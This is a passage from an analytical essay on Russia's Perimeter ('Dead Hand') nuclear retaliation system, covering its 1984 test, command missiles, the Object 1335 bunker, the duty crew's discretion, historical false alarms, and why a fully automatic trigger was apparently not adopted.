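On 13 November 1984 the Soviet Union tested the whole chain. In Blair's reconstruction, the General Staff, working from a simulated war room in Leningrad, activated a radio station in the Moscow military district. The station sent the launch order to a command missile at the Kapustin Yar test site, near the lower Volga. This was a converted SS-20, a medium-range missile normally carried on a truck. It flew within radio range of SS-18 heavy missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed the order. One SS-18 then launched from its silo and flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked both missiles, and the launches looked like an ordinary test.

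Blair says that the SS-18 took off 40 minutes after the command missile. He also says that a command missile flies for 30 minutes, and a medium-range one would probably come down sooner, so the SS-18 must have taken off after the broadcast had ended. It did not need that long to get ready, since Korobushin put readiness at 60 seconds. Perhaps the order contained a delay, or the organisers wanted a gap between the launches.

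The test is good evidence that the relay worked in peacetime with one command missile and one silo, on equipment the organisers had prepared. No flight test could show how the radio links would perform after hundreds of nuclear explosions.

Rodina dates Perimeter's entry into combat duty to January 1985, two months after the test. Kataev's date, the early 1980s, is compatible with this if he meant only the missiles. They first flew successfully in 1979 and could have been usable well before the military accepted the complete system. January 1985 is the better date for the whole system, and it fits with the November test, which looks like a final trial.

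### Gorn, Sirena and Sirena-M

A small number of command missiles in known silos would be an obvious target for anyone trying to prevent retaliation, but mobile launchers are harder to find. The first mobile version, Gorn, used the SS-20, the same type of missile that Blair describes in the 1984 test. It was in service only briefly, because a 1987 treaty with the United States required the Soviet Union to destroy its SS-20s.

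Its successor, Sirena, used the Topol, a truck-mounted intercontinental missile that Western governments call the SS-25. This matches Blair's 1993 statement that some command missiles were on SS-25 launchers. Russia based Sirena at Yur'ya, in the Kirov region, roughly 800 kilometres (500 miles) from Moscow and within the 600-mile range that Blair gives for the bunker's signal.

The replacement is Sirena-M, a modified version of the newer Yars missile. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022) reported signs of a flight test in early June 2022, from the Plesetsk test site in northern Russia to the Kura range in Kamchatka. Russia had closed the airspace along the route from 6 to 9 June. The United States did not appear to send the reconnaissance aircraft that normally observes such tests. This was slight evidence against a test, but the site concluded that one had probably taken place. On 8 August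 it relayed news that new command missiles had arrived at Yur'ya.

### Where the order could come from

The radio bunker Blair describes is at Chekhov, close to the headquarters in Moscow, so an attack heavy enough to destroy the General Staff might well hit Chekhov too. The Soviet Union therefore needed posts that were farther away, harder to destroy or able to move.

Podvig says the system includes airborne command posts. An aircraft has no fixed position for an attacker to target, but it has to take off in time and can stay up only while its fuel lasts. A command post inside a mountain is easy to find, so it has to survive being hit.

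Object 1335, code-named Grot ("grotto"), is inside Mount Kosvinsky Kamen in the northern Urals, more than 1,300 kilometres from Moscow. Its designers aimed for what Soviet planners called "absolute" protection, the ability to withstand a direct nuclear strike. The Dossier Center, an independent Russian investigative group, found a photograph of a poster on the history of military unit 20003, which operates the site. Podvig published a machine translation of the poster's chronology.

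According to the poster, engineers first proposed a post of this kind between 1975 and 1980. They also showed for the first time that deeply buried antennas were feasible, and a design bureau began looking for a site. In February 1981 the Military-Industrial Commission ordered technical proposals for Grot as the backup central command post of the Rocket Forces. Surveyors measured the rock's electrical conductivity and confirmed what the chronology calls its unique "radio transparency". Low-frequency waves pass through poorly conducting rock, so the site offered a way to transmit from deep inside the mountain. The commission approved construction on 25 January 1982, and the work has continued under presidential decrees ever since.

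According to InternetUA's *Deep under the Urals they are hiding the "Dead Hand"* (2026), a summary of the Sunday Times report on the site, Object 1335 would send long-wave radio signals to command missiles on mobile launchers, and the missiles would pass a coded order to the surviving silos. Blair described the same route, but starting from the bunker at Chekhov.

Construction at Kosvinsky had been under way for only three years when Perimeter entered service, so the first duty crews probably worked somewhere else, most likely at Chekhov. In 1993 Blair wrote that Russia was still building deep command posts in the Urals, with hardened antennas for reaching submerged submarines. He did not name Kosvinsky, but the description fits it.

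### What the builders bought

In September 2026 the Dossier Center, The Sunday Times and the Danish investigative outlet Danwatch published a joint investigation of Object 1335. Danwatch had collected more than two million Russian military procurement documents from a public database in 2024. It used automated scripts and servers in Russia, Kazakhstan and Belarus to get around access restrictions. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) reports that the Russian defence ministry began placing thousands of orders for the site in 2018.

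NV's *Russia upgrades secret Ural bunker tied to 'Dead Hand' nuclear command system* (2026) lists at least 22,000 tonnes of steel, 56,500 tonnes of cement, 170 kilometres of steel pipe and about 600 kilometres of electrical cable ordered by August 2024. Danwatch counted only what it could document with certainty, so the real totals are probably higher. Purchases peaked in 2020 and 2021. According to The Insider, contractors used 361 kilometres of cable and 160 ventilation units in 2020 alone.

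Professor Per Goltermann of the Technical University of Denmark estimated how much concrete the cement would make. The Insider gives his estimate as 150,000 square metres, and NV gives it as 150,000 cubic metres. NV's version must be right, because it implies about 377 kilograms of cement per cubic metre, an ordinary mix for strong concrete.

Construction records refer to at least 24 underground spaces, and the main entrance is about 2.5 kilometres in a straight line from the emergency exits. A former soldier said staff could travel through the tunnels by bus. Satellite images appear to show six new entrances. The builders bought filters against chemical and biological agents and radioactive dust, along with electrical equipment designed to withstand earthquakes and explosions.

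The cooling plant is the best clue to what is inside. The Dossier Center found that in 2019 Russia bought refrigeration equipment with a combined capacity of around 5 megawatts, enough to remove the body heat of 50,000 people at rest, at about 100 watts each. Even with generous spare capacity, a plant that size is mainly for machines, such as transmitters and computers that run continuously. People work there too, as one procurement document calls for permanent facilities for staff on combat duty. Neither purchase shows how the staff and the equipment share the launch decision.

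### Was the system ever off?

Danwatch wrote that military analysts had believed for decades that Object 1335 was dormant, and presented the building work as the reactivation of Dead Hand. Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear security expert at Stanford University, told Danwatch that the simplest explanation was that Russia was probably putting the system back into operation. Podvig accepts that Russia has greatly improved the facility, but he rejects the word "reactivated" because, in his view, the unit's chronology leaves no doubt that the site had been operating for some time and that nobody had deactivated it.

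Russian officers have published a partial account of the modernisation. Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who helped create Perimeter in the 1970s, says that Vladimir Putin signed a secret decree in May 2005 for a new control element of the system. Khalin led the modernisation until 2010, by which time engineers had tested the new equipment and sent it to Grot, according to BlackSeaNews' *"Doomsday bunker" built for Putin in the Urals in case of nuclear war*. Khalin says the modernised system can work in automatic mode. In 2022 he wrote that work was under way to put Perimeter's automation system at Object 1335 on experimental combat duty. Colonel Y. Andreyev wrote in 2025 that the facility had gone on full combat duty in 2023, after years of trial operation.

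Andreyev's date is the best evidence for Danwatch's side, because a post that went on combat duty in 2023 was presumably not on duty in 2022. But Khalin was writing about new automation equipment, and armed forces put new equipment through trials even when it replaces equipment that already works. Andreyev may have meant the same equipment, or the newly built part of the complex.

Perimeter would have stayed active even if the mountain had been idle, because Object 1335 is one of many reserve command posts. The command missiles were at Yur'ya, where Russia was replacing them in 2022, and a country does not usually buy new missiles for a system it has switched off. Podvig is right about the system and probably right about the mountain, though the evidence for the mountain is weaker.

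The investigation's experts also gave reasons for the expense. Andy Weber, a former American assistant secretary of defence, thinks that Putin is paranoid about decapitation strikes. Yesina's article links the work to America's use of bunker-busting bombs in Iran. Those attacks can't be the original cause, because the United States first bombed Iran's buried nuclear sites in June 2025, after the last of the orders that Danwatch counted. Lewis's broader explanation, that Russia is worried about increasingly accurate American conventional weapons, fits the dates better. Podvig thinks the work can be explained without paranoia, because any country with nuclear forces wants a command post that can survive an attack.

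## What the duty officers could decide

Once the sensors have detected explosions and the line to the General Staff is dead, a launch depends on the duty crew. Most of what outsiders know about the crew comes from Yarynich, who visited the bunkers in the early 1980s and later talked about the system to the journalists Nicholas Thompson and David Hoffman. Yarynich thought the crew was the system's main safeguard, but Podvig doubts that having a crew makes much difference.

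### Three officers in a buried sphere

Hoffman's obituary of Yarynich in West Hawaii Today describes spherical concrete bunkers, deep underground, where "a handful of duty officers" might one day decide whether to launch. Beudot's essay *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* relies heavily on *The Dead Hand* (2009), Hoffman's history of the late Cold War arms race. Beudot gives the number of officers as three and the Russian name of the bunkers as *shariki*, or little balls, and places the officers under the Urals in 1985. That date is probably too early, because in November 1983 the command post inside Mount Kosvinsky was still a waterlogged tunnel where construction crews were blasting rock, and Yarynich struggled for ten days to get a radio signal out of it.

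Thompson writes that the decision would fall to whoever was on duty, perhaps a high minister sent in during the crisis or a 25-year-old junior officer just out of military academy. This is consistent with Hoffman's account if his three officers were the ordinary shift and a minister might join them when war looked likely. But Thompson says "maybe" about both possibilities, and he may have been imagining who could be there rather than reporting who was assigned.

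The difference between the minister and the junior officer matters because a minister who had left Moscow the day before would know how bad the crisis was, whether the two sides were still talking, and whether the leaders expected an attack. The junior officer would have only his training and his instrument readings to go on.

Descriptions of the duty officers' instruments are sketchy. Thompson imagines sensors that have gone off, timers running and a checklist to follow. Podvig imagines a red light on a panel. Both are outsiders illustrating a point, and neither claims to have seen the room. Even Yarynich was unsure about the current equipment. He told Thompson that the system was always being upgraded, so the crew might now launch with a key or some other secure switch instead of a button.

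The officers underground would probably feel a large explosion nearby, and they could try the line to Moscow themselves. Thompson's article mentions no other way for them to check the equipment's findings, such as a radio tuned to civilian stations or a telephone to another garrison. They may well have had both, since a command post is full of communications equipment.

### Permission or instruction

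Yarynich stressed that the people in the bunker "can" launch, meaning that they are permitted to. When Thompson asked what he would do if he were alone in the bunker, Yarynich answered that he could not say whether he would push the button.

Hoffman is less hopeful. In a passage from his book that Beudot quotes, he writes that the crews, "if well drilled, would naturally push the button" once they had completed their short checklist. Thompson made the same objection to Yarynich in person, arguing that the person in the bunker is a soldier trained to follow checklists, and that he has every reason to think the enemy has just destroyed his country and everyone he knows. Blair's account leaves even less room for a decision, since the small team he describes only carries out mechanical procedures.

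Podvig wrote in 2025 that outsiders don't know how much autonomy the operators of the reserve command post had. But he thinks somebody in the chain of command would still have had to assess the whole situation, even with the leadership out of contact. By then most of that chain would be dead or unreachable, so that person would probably have been in the bunker.

Yarynich is a good witness that a person had to act before anything launched, but a weaker one on what the crew's orders said. The word "can" leaves open whether the officers were also free to refuse, and Yarynich, who helped to build the communications, might never have seen the orders. Training could also have settled the matter, whatever the orders said. If every drill ended with a launch, a crew would come to treat permission to launch as an instruction. Yarynich was unsure whether he would have launched, which is slight evidence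 that he thought the officers had a real choice, though few people would tell an American reporter that they would certainly have fired.

### The crew against the circuit

In September 2026, while discussing Khalin's statement that the modernised system can work in automatic mode, Podvig asked, "Does it really matter how the key is turned?" An officer can see the red light and turn the key, or a wire can carry the signal from the light to the key's circuit. He thinks the difference is not particularly large if the purpose is to launch when a set of conditions holds. Yarynich, by contrast, saw the crew as a "last layer of sanity", a phrase Beudot takes from Hoffman's book.

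A simple model shows where the disagreement lies. Let f be the chance, during one crisis, that the equipment registers all its conditions as met when there has been no decapitation strike. Let q be the chance that the crew then fires, and r the chance that it fires after a real attack. Assume that the equipment detects every real attack. The chance of an accidental launch is then f × q, and the chance of a reply to a real attack is r. For a circuit with no crew, q and r are both 100 per cent.

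All the numbers below are invented. They set f at 1 in 10,000.

| | q | r | Accidental launch in one crisis | Reply to a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 100% | 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 100% |
| Obedient crew | 95% | 95% | About 1 in 10,500 | 95% |
| Reluctant crew | 50% | 50% | 1 in 20,000 | 50% |
| Discerning crew | 10% | 90% | 1 in 100,000 | 90% |

Podvig describes the obedient crew, and he is right that it hardly differs from a wire. The reluctant crew halves both the risk of an accident and the chance of a reply, but an engineer could do the same by adding an electronic coin toss to the circuit. Only the discerning crew does something the circuit cannot, cutting accidents by nine-tenths while giving up a tenth of the replies.

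The same point holds for any numbers. Let a be the chance of a real decapitation strike during the crisis, V the value that the leaders place on a reply, and C the harm done by an accidental launch. The arrangement is worth a × r × V − f × q × C. If the crew cannot tell a real attack from a false one, q and r are the same number, p, and the expression becomes p × (aV − fC). If aV − fC is positive, the leaders do best with p at 100 per cent, which an automatic circuit would provide, and if it is negative, they do best with p at zero, which means leaving the system off. A crew that fires equally often in both cases is therefore never the best choice. To be the best choice, the crew must have q well below r, which requires information that the equipment lacks.

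Analysts take f seriously. RAND, an American research organisation, used fault trees (diagrams that trace an accident back to the failures behind it) to examine three ways an inadvertent nuclear conflict could start: a false alarm in an early-warning system, the escalation of a conventional war near Russia, and a false indication of attack by Dead Hand. In the model here, the last of these leads to a launch only if the crew goes along with it.

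Having three officers might help, but the accounts don't say how many of them must agree before the crew can fire. Suppose each officer alone would fire in 70 per cent of false alarms and 95 per cent of real attacks. If all three must agree and they judge independently, the crew would fire in 34 per cent of false alarms and 86 per cent of real attacks, which is a large improvement. If any one of them can fire alone, the rate for false alarms rises to 97 per cent. But three officers in one small room, looking at the same light, are unlikely to judge independently. If the two juniors defer to the senior, the crew is no better than one officer.

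Yarynich's own reason for thinking that a crew might refuse does not fit the model well. Beudot quotes him, from Hoffman's book, asking what the point of firing would be "if half the globe is already wiped out". An officer who thinks this way will refuse after either a false alarm or a real attack, because in both cases he believes that the attack is real and that revenge is useless, so q and r are both low, as in the reluctant crew.

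A planner would call a low r a defect. It is also a defect in the model, which counts every reply to a real attack as a success. Yarynich apparently disagreed. He valued the possibility of saying no to mass destruction, and a crew that refuses after a real attack spares millions of people who had no part in it. Whether a low r is good or bad depends on whether a reply still does any good once deterrence has failed, which can't be determined from facts about the bunker.

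### The order that one division obeyed

In the mid-1970s, Soviet officers at all but one of about thirty command centres used their judgement and disregarded a mistaken alert order. Yarynich describes the incident on page 208 of his book. Podvig described the order as one to go on combat alert in his 2025 paper, but as a preliminary command in 2026.

A footnote in the 2025 paper explains that Yarynich used "preliminary command" in another sense, for an order that raises the alert level of all systems in a crisis. The mistaken order was of that kind, so it did not enable a launch, and the incident was less dangerous than the 2026 wording suggests.

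One centre out of about thirty is roughly 3 per cent, which would be far too low a value of q for the bunker, because the order arrived in peacetime, with no explosions and with working telephones. According to Beudot, who again relies on Hoffman, the officers who held back either did nothing or called headquarters to ask whether the order was genuine. During exercises, too, many officers tried to call back and confirm a launch order before carrying it out.

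The bunker crew gets its authority only after the line to the General Staff has gone dead, so it cannot count on a telephone call, which is otherwise an excellent safeguard. Officers who had learned over their careers to call back to check an order that looked odd would be unable to do so.

The incident also can't be used to estimate r, because nobody knows how many of those centres would have obeyed a genuine order in a real crisis. The habit of ringing back during exercises suggests that some of the caution was plain reluctance, which would have delayed real orders as well as false ones.

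### What Petrov decided

Stanislav Petrov is popularly credited with saving the world on the night of 26 September 1983 by refusing to believe a computer. He was the officer in charge at Serpukhov-15, the command centre for the Soviet early-warning satellites, seven of which were working at the time. The computer reported one missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more, which it classed as a missile attack. The crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. But the satellites also transmitted a picture, and the operators watching it could not confirm any launch. Petrov reported to the next command post up that the alarm was false.

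Podvig accepts that Petrov judged correctly but disputes how much depended on him. The computer had already sent the alarm up the chain, apparently as far as the General Staff. Petrov's centre reported to the General Staff through the early-warning army and then the Air Defence Forces, so officers at three higher levels could still have rejected the alarm. Alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly. Podvig has found no evidence that anyone there was about to treat this one as real, and he thinks they would probably have recognised it as false without Petrov, though Petrov's report helped. In his view, the most serious step they could have taken was to send the preliminary command, after which the forces would have waited for explosions, and there would have been none.

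This is convincing as an account of the procedure, but a little less so as a prediction of what frightened men would have done in a very tense autumn, since the system technically allowed a launch on warning alone. Still, the usual story gives Petrov a power he did not have, because he was assessing an alarm and had nothing to launch.

By his own account, he thought a surprise attack was unlikely even in that bad year. He expected a real American attack to involve far more than a handful of missiles, and he knew that the satellite system was new and gave false alarms. These reasons and the picture gave him grounds for doubt that were independent of the computer's verdict. In the model's terms, he could keep q low without giving up on r.

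An officer in the bunker would lack most of Petrov's reasons for doubt. The crew has launch authority only if the leaders have already sent the preliminary command, so an attack would not be a surprise. The crew may not know whether there has been one explosion or hundreds. Sensors that register a flash, a shock and a pressure wave together give an officer much less reason for suspicion than a new satellite does. Radars and other command posts could also have corrected Petrov if he was wrong, whereas an officer in the bunker who wrongly refused to fire might be cancelling the whole Soviet retaliation.

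### A chip that cost 47 cents

American officers in June 1980 had better information than Petrov but trusted it less. Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the episode from declassified documents. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) collected data from all the warning satellites and radars and sent its analysis to other command centres, including that of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers. The officers there had two sets of displays, one showing readings directly from some of the sensors and the other showing NORAD's figures.

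NORAD constantly sent a message over the link giving the number of incoming missiles, normally zero, to show that the circuit was working. A faulty 47-cent computer chip began putting 2s into the message. On 28 May the number 2,020 appeared at the Strategic Air Command for six seconds, and nobody called a conference. On 3 June the false numbers lasted longer.

At 2:25 that morning the command's display showed 2 submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. By one account the officers phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. At 2:27 the duty controller nevertheless sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. NORAD declared the all-clear at 2:28, and the crews soon received orders to shut the engines down. At 2:31 the display showed 2,020 land-based missiles.

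The false numbers then reached the Pentagon, where a display at one point showed 220 missiles as having already landed. NORAD assessed the information as false at 2:40. Nine minutes later the Pentagon's duty officer raised the matter to a higher-level conference anyway, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The conference ended at 2:57, 32 minutes after the first false reading and 29 minutes after the first all-clear.

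The error happened again on 6 June, while NORAD was running the faulty configuration to try to reproduce it. The Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft again within two minutes, and kept its alert going for 13 minutes after the conference ended.

Podvig concludes that a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". Although the sensors showed no attack, the operators gave a lot of weight to a display of random numbers because their procedures specified what to do when numbers appeared. He suggests it might have helped to give officers a checklist option for when they did not trust the equipment and did not know why it was behaving oddly.

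This is only one set of incidents, not a controlled test of how readily people defer to machines. A Senate report by Barry Goldwater and Gary Hart found that on 3 June all the command posts were convinced the data were wrong. The officers also took only steps they could undo, such as starting engines. People who will start an engine on a doubtful signal may still refuse to fire a missile on one. For both reasons, the episode probably makes officers look more dangerous than they would be with a launch key.

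It does weaken the idea that disbelief is enough to prevent a launch. These officers thought the display was wrong but kept following the procedure, and q depends on what a crew does, whatever it believes. The bunker crew would also lack the easiest check. Anyone in the Pentagon could tell that 220 missiles had not landed on the United States, but three men in a sealed sphere could not be as sure about the Soviet Union.

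### Officers who thought the war had begun

Before Yarynich saw Perimeter, he had watched a missile command post on what looked like the first day of a nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when he was 25, his headquarters sent him to a missile division at Nizhny Tagil, in the Urals, to make sure that it received its orders from Moscow and, if necessary, launched on time. In *On the brink of the abyss in the Urals*, Yarynich (2012) recalls a telegraph tape that read "Brontosaurus". This was the order to switch all radio communications to wartime frequencies, and the General Staff could never send it in peacetime.

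The lieutenant colonel on duty took the tape with trembling hands and said that he knew what it meant. Yarynich saw astonishment in people's faces, then detachment and despair. On the journey he had asked himself why he should help to destroy America, but he had pushed the thought aside and checked the command post. The order to launch never came, so nobody there had to decide anything. But he remembered people who were horrified and kept working, which fits Hoffman's description of a well-drilled crew much better than the idea that the officers were a last layer of sanity.

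Victor Yesin was a young lieutenant with the Soviet missiles in Cuba, which carried one-megaton warheads and could reach Washington. He said 47 years later that he and his colleagues had decided to launch if the Americans attacked their positions from the air. They had the technical means, he said, and would have launched if the raid had left them time.

People can be wrong about what they would have done, especially half a century later. Taken at face value, though, Yesin's story implies a high r, meaning that officers under attack would fire. It also implies a high q. An American air raid could have used ordinary bombs, so these officers were ready to start a nuclear exchange without waiting for a nuclear explosion. Men who believe they are under attack may fire even if they have misunderstood the attack, and the bunker crew would have better evidence of a nuclear attack than Yesin's unit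 would have needed to fire.

### The faults a crew could catch

The evidence favours Podvig when the sensors correctly detect an explosion that is not an attack, such as an accidental warhead explosion near Moscow that cuts the communication lines. The officers would see the same signs as after a decapitation strike, and most would probably fire. But the evidence favours Yarynich when the equipment has broken. If the panel indicates that the General Staff is dead but an officer reaches it by telephone, he needs little courage not to turn the key.

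How much the crew helps therefore depends on which kind of error is more common. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that f is 1 in 10,000, with nine-tenths of it from broken equipment and a tenth from real explosions that the system misreads. If the crew fires in 10 per cent of the first cases and 90 per cent of the second, q is 18 per cent overall, and the crew prevents 82 per cent of accidental launches. If engineers then add sensors and cross-checks that remove 99 per cent of the equipment faults, the system becomes much safer, but nearly all the remaining errors are misread explosions, which the crew seldom recognises. The crew now prevents only about 17 per cent of the remaining accidental launches.

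Better equipment would also give the officers more reason to obey it. If one crisis in a thousand brings a real decapitation strike, the light is right about 91 per cent of the time in the first version and about 99 per cent in the improved one. An officer who knows this will hesitate less, and he may begin to accept false alarms from broken equipment that he used to catch.

Outside information would help with this, but more officers would not help much. Radio stations in Leningrad, Kiev and Novosibirsk would probably still be broadcasting after an accident near Moscow, whereas most would be silent after an all-out attack. Giving the officers an ordinary radio receiver, with an aerial that survived, and ordering them to listen before turning the key could lower q a good deal and leave r almost unchanged.

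## Why the fully automatic version was not adopted

A fully automatic Perimeter would not have depended on a crew's judgement. Soviet engineers designed an automatic trigger, and at least one senior party official wanted a fully automatic system, but there is good evidence that the Soviet Union had not adopted one by 1985. The evidence about why comes mostly from retired men who contradicted one another and, in one case, himself.

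### Belyakov's complaint

In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's defence-industry department, wrote an internal memorandum on ways to make the strategic forces more effective. Podvig published a translated extract in 2006 on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. Belyakov complained, among other things, that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system". The top command would activate it in a crisis, "with a notification to the adversary". He considered the proposal extremely important militarily and politically.

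Specialists would now call Belyakov's "fully automated" system "automatic". Once someone switches on an automatic system (*avtomaticheskiy* in Russian), it gives the launch order itself when the conditions are met. In an automated one (*avtomatizirovannyy*), machines check the conditions and a person gives the order. English writers often use the two words interchangeably, and Podvig sometimes does too.

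The memorandum is strong evidence that no such system was in service when Belyakov wrote. His department supervised the industry that would have built it, so he would almost certainly have known about it. Perimeter went on combat duty in January 1985, so he was asking for something beyond it. Podvig and Khodorkovsky both conclude from the memorandum that nobody had implemented the idea, and for 1985 they are almost certainly right.

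It is unclear from Belyakov's complaint why the proposal got so little attention. The proposal would have removed the crew. As Podvig reads it, the leaders would also presumably have sent the preliminary command when the crisis began, instead of waiting for warning of an attack. They would also have told the United States about the system, whereas they were keeping Perimeter secret. An official who disliked any one of these changes had a reason to ignore the proposal.

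### What the insiders told Hines

Yarynich said that the high command had rejected several automatic designs before 1985. If so, Belyakov was reviving an idea the military had already rejected more than once. Hines's interviews from 1992 and 1993 are the best check on this account, but they conflict. Several of the men he interviewed said the automatic trigger had been deployed for use in a crisis, while one general said its development had stopped (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*).

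Korobushin was the first to mention the system to Hines, on 10 December 1992. Hines recalled that Korobushin brought it up rather spontaneously and with anger. Hines had asked about Presidential Directive 59, a 1980 American targeting policy that press accounts had linked to early strikes on Soviet leaders and command posts. Korobushin replied that such a policy would have been futile because the automatic system would work even if every leader were dead and every nuclear command centre destroyed.

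Hines and colleagues wrote up this conversation from notes, so the exact wording may be unreliable. Korobushin does seem to have meant a system that could launch without the duty crew, because he said it would work with every command centre gone, and the duty crew sits in a command centre. On its own, his remark that nobody needed to push a button could refer only to the crews at the silos, whom the command missiles do bypass. In 2006 Podvig told a reader of his website that launching missiles without their local crews has little or nothing to do with an automatic response.

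In a June 1993 interview with Hines, Kataev said that each command missile had its own automatic trigger. He did not mention a bunker crew or a test of the line to the General Staff. He said the expectation was that all the decision makers would be dead by the time the command missiles flew.

Kataev's account is hard to reconcile with the memorandum, because he was senior adviser to the head of the department that Belyakov led in 1985. If triggers of this kind were already in place, it is odd that Belyakov complained about the neglect of a proposal to create an automatic system. Belyakov may have wanted a more ambitious system, but more probably Kataev was describing a design he had seen on paper and had come to believe, eight years later, that the military had deployed it. Kataev's dates are also too early. Hines understood from him that the command missiles were operational by the mid to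 late 1970s, but the first successful flight came only in the last week of 1979.

Colonel General Andrian Danilevich worked in the General Staff from 1964 to 1990 and directed the writing of its secret three-volume strategy manual. Hines asked him about the Dead Hand four days after meeting Korobushin. Danilevich first said that the Soviet Union had built a system that would launch a command missile only if seismic readings showed a massive hit, and that this missile would signal the remaining weapons to launch automatically. Hines pointed out that somebody had to push a button to launch the equivalent American missile. Danilevich answered, "Yes, that's right," and added that the signal then went out automatically.

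A little later he said that an automatic system was dangerous because "automation is automation", and that the idea had been rejected and never developed in practice. He then listed the places that could send a launch order, ending with "the system of automatic missiles".

These statements can just about be reconciled. Danilevich may have used "automatic" for the relay, in which a command missile launches the missiles in their silos without their crews, and objected only to an automatic trigger for the command missile itself. The seismic readings fit this interpretation, since Perimeter needs evidence of explosions whether or not a person makes the final decision. But the interview is a poor basis for certainty, because Hines's recording is unclear at the point where Danilevich said whether anyone was carrying out the idea, and the transcript has only a guess in brackets.

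Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of the missile industry's main research institute, TsNIIMash, gave the most useful account in September 1993. He said he had helped design the Dead Hand trigger and present it to the military leadership. The director of his institute and Oleg Baklanov, a senior figure on the industrial side, accepted the concept, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev of the General Staff rejected it on Korobushin's advice. Surikov said the trigger system "was never realized".

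If Surikov was right, Korobushin told an American that Russia had a system he himself had helped to stop. He had a possible motive, since he was arguing that an American plan to kill the Soviet leadership could never have worked, and an automatic reply made that argument much stronger. He may also have opposed one design and described another, or Surikov may have misremembered who advised Akhromeev.

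Surikov is still the most persuasive of the four witnesses. He had worked on the trigger and had good reason to claim it had gone into service, yet he said it had not. Danilevich, Akhromeev's assistant for doctrine from 1984, was on the opposite side of the dispute and also said the idea had been rejected. Korobushin and Kataev support each other's accounts, but they were not independent.

Hines concluded that the institute had probably designed the trigger and possibly built a prototype, but that it was unclear whether it was ever fully deployed. Burr and Savranskaya cite two later writers, the military analyst Steven Zaloga in 2002 and Blair in 2003, who held that the system became operational with an automatic trigger, though Blair later softened his position. Belyakov's memorandum, written at the time by somebody in a position to know, is further evidence against deployment, but it cannot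 rule out a change after 1985. The main evidence for those later years is Surikov's "never", which carries some weight because he stayed at the institute until 1992.

### Fear of an accident

Hines's summary of Surikov's account names the people who accepted and rejected the trigger but does not give their reasons. Akhromeev could have explained his decision, but he died in 1991, more than a year before Korobushin mentioned the system to Hines.

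The reason Danilevich gave was that an automatic system was very dangerous because it could cause an accidental nuclear war. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* gives a more specific version of the same fear, that nobody might be able to stop the launch sequence in the original plan for Perimeter.

This is the best documented of the possible reasons, but the documentation is thin. Danilevich was talking to an American after the Cold War, when having been cautious reflected well on a Soviet general, and the chapter cites no Soviet document for the decision. Still, the fear was reasonable, and it would explain why the military accepted the command missiles but refused the automatic trigger.

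The early switch-on in Belyakov's scheme would have given a cautious officer more to worry about than the missing crew. Suppose the equipment is equally likely to register a false attack in every hour it is on. Switching it on for all of a thirteen-day crisis, instead of for two hours after an alarm, makes a false result about 156 times as likely. Removing a crew that would have stopped nine in ten false launches multiplies the danger by a further ten, while removing one that would have obeyed the panel 95 per cent of the time adds only about 5 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the early switch-on adds more risk than removing the crew in both cases. Akhromeev could therefore have rejected such a scheme even if he had little faith in duty officers.

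Distrust of the equipment is a separate reason, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Burr and Savranskaya quote the study's summary of Danilevich, according to which the Soviets considered automatic triggers "too dangerous and unreliable". In the taped answer, Danilevich talked about danger and accidental war, and "unreliable" seems to be an interpretation added in the summary.

Soviet officers distrusted their early-warning system. Danilevich told Hines that firing as soon as sensors detected an attack was problematic because things like flocks of geese caused false warnings. He said this led to a new procedure in which several people took part in the decision. But Perimeter's sensors detect nuclear explosions, which a flock of geese cannot imitate. It is only an inference that the officers distrusted these sensors as well as the radars.

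### Control from the centre

Blair described strict central control of the unlock codes, and Akhromeev broadly confirmed this. He told Hines in 1991 that the General Staff had set out in the early 1970s to secure absolute control over nuclear weapons and prevent unauthorised use, and was confident by the middle of the decade that it had succeeded. Danilevich said that work on guaranteeing a launch came after the work on preventing one. Officers who had spent years preventing unauthorised launches may have disliked a fully automatic system for that reason.

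The centralisation is well documented, but its influence on this decision is inferred. The inference is weak because the same culture could just as easily have favoured the machine. A junior officer in a bunker may refuse to fire, or may fire when the leaders would have waited, while a circuit does exactly what it was designed to do. Anyone concerned mainly with obedience to the centre would have had good reason to trust the circuit more. Jeffrey Lewis, whom Khodorkovsky cites on this point, uses the Soviet hierarchy to explain why the leaders wanted Perimeter at all, arguing that they feared the whole structure beneath them would collapse if they were destroyed.

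By putting Perimeter into service, the leaders let subordinates act without them, which contradicts the stronger version of the argument, that they would allow no machine or subordinate to do so. They did insist on giving permission beforehand, through the preliminary command. But Belyakov's proposal also required prior permission, because the top command would have had to activate the system, so this requirement cannot explain why they accepted Perimeter and not his proposal.

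The leaders' feelings about nuclear weapons do not settle the question either. Danilevich described a 1972 exercise in which Brezhnev had to press a button for a simulated retaliatory strike. Brezhnev turned pale, his hand trembled, and he asked the defence minister several times whether this was definitely an exercise. A man so frightened of launching might well refuse to leave the decision to a machine, but he might also welcome one that spared him from making it. Illarionov told interviewers that neither Khrushchev nor Brezhnev wanted to take personal responsibility for ordering a launch.

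The General Staff's wish to choose the size of its reply would explain the rejection better than a general preference for control. Danilevich said that the General Staff began to plan limited nuclear replies in the 1980s. Soviet officials publicly threatened to answer even a single American weapon with everything they had, but he said the leaders would in practice have met to discuss what to do. Kataev described no check on whether the leadership in Moscow was still alive, so with his triggers switched on, a single explosion might have launched the surviving missiles while the leaders were still meeting.

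Nobody told Hines that this was why the military rejected the fully automatic version, so this explanation too is an inference. Kataev and Korobushin also denied that the Soviet Union had ever accepted limited strikes. But Kirshin doubted that Korobushin would have known about such matters, and considered Danilevich among the best informed officers in the armed forces on them.

### Neglect, or a refusal

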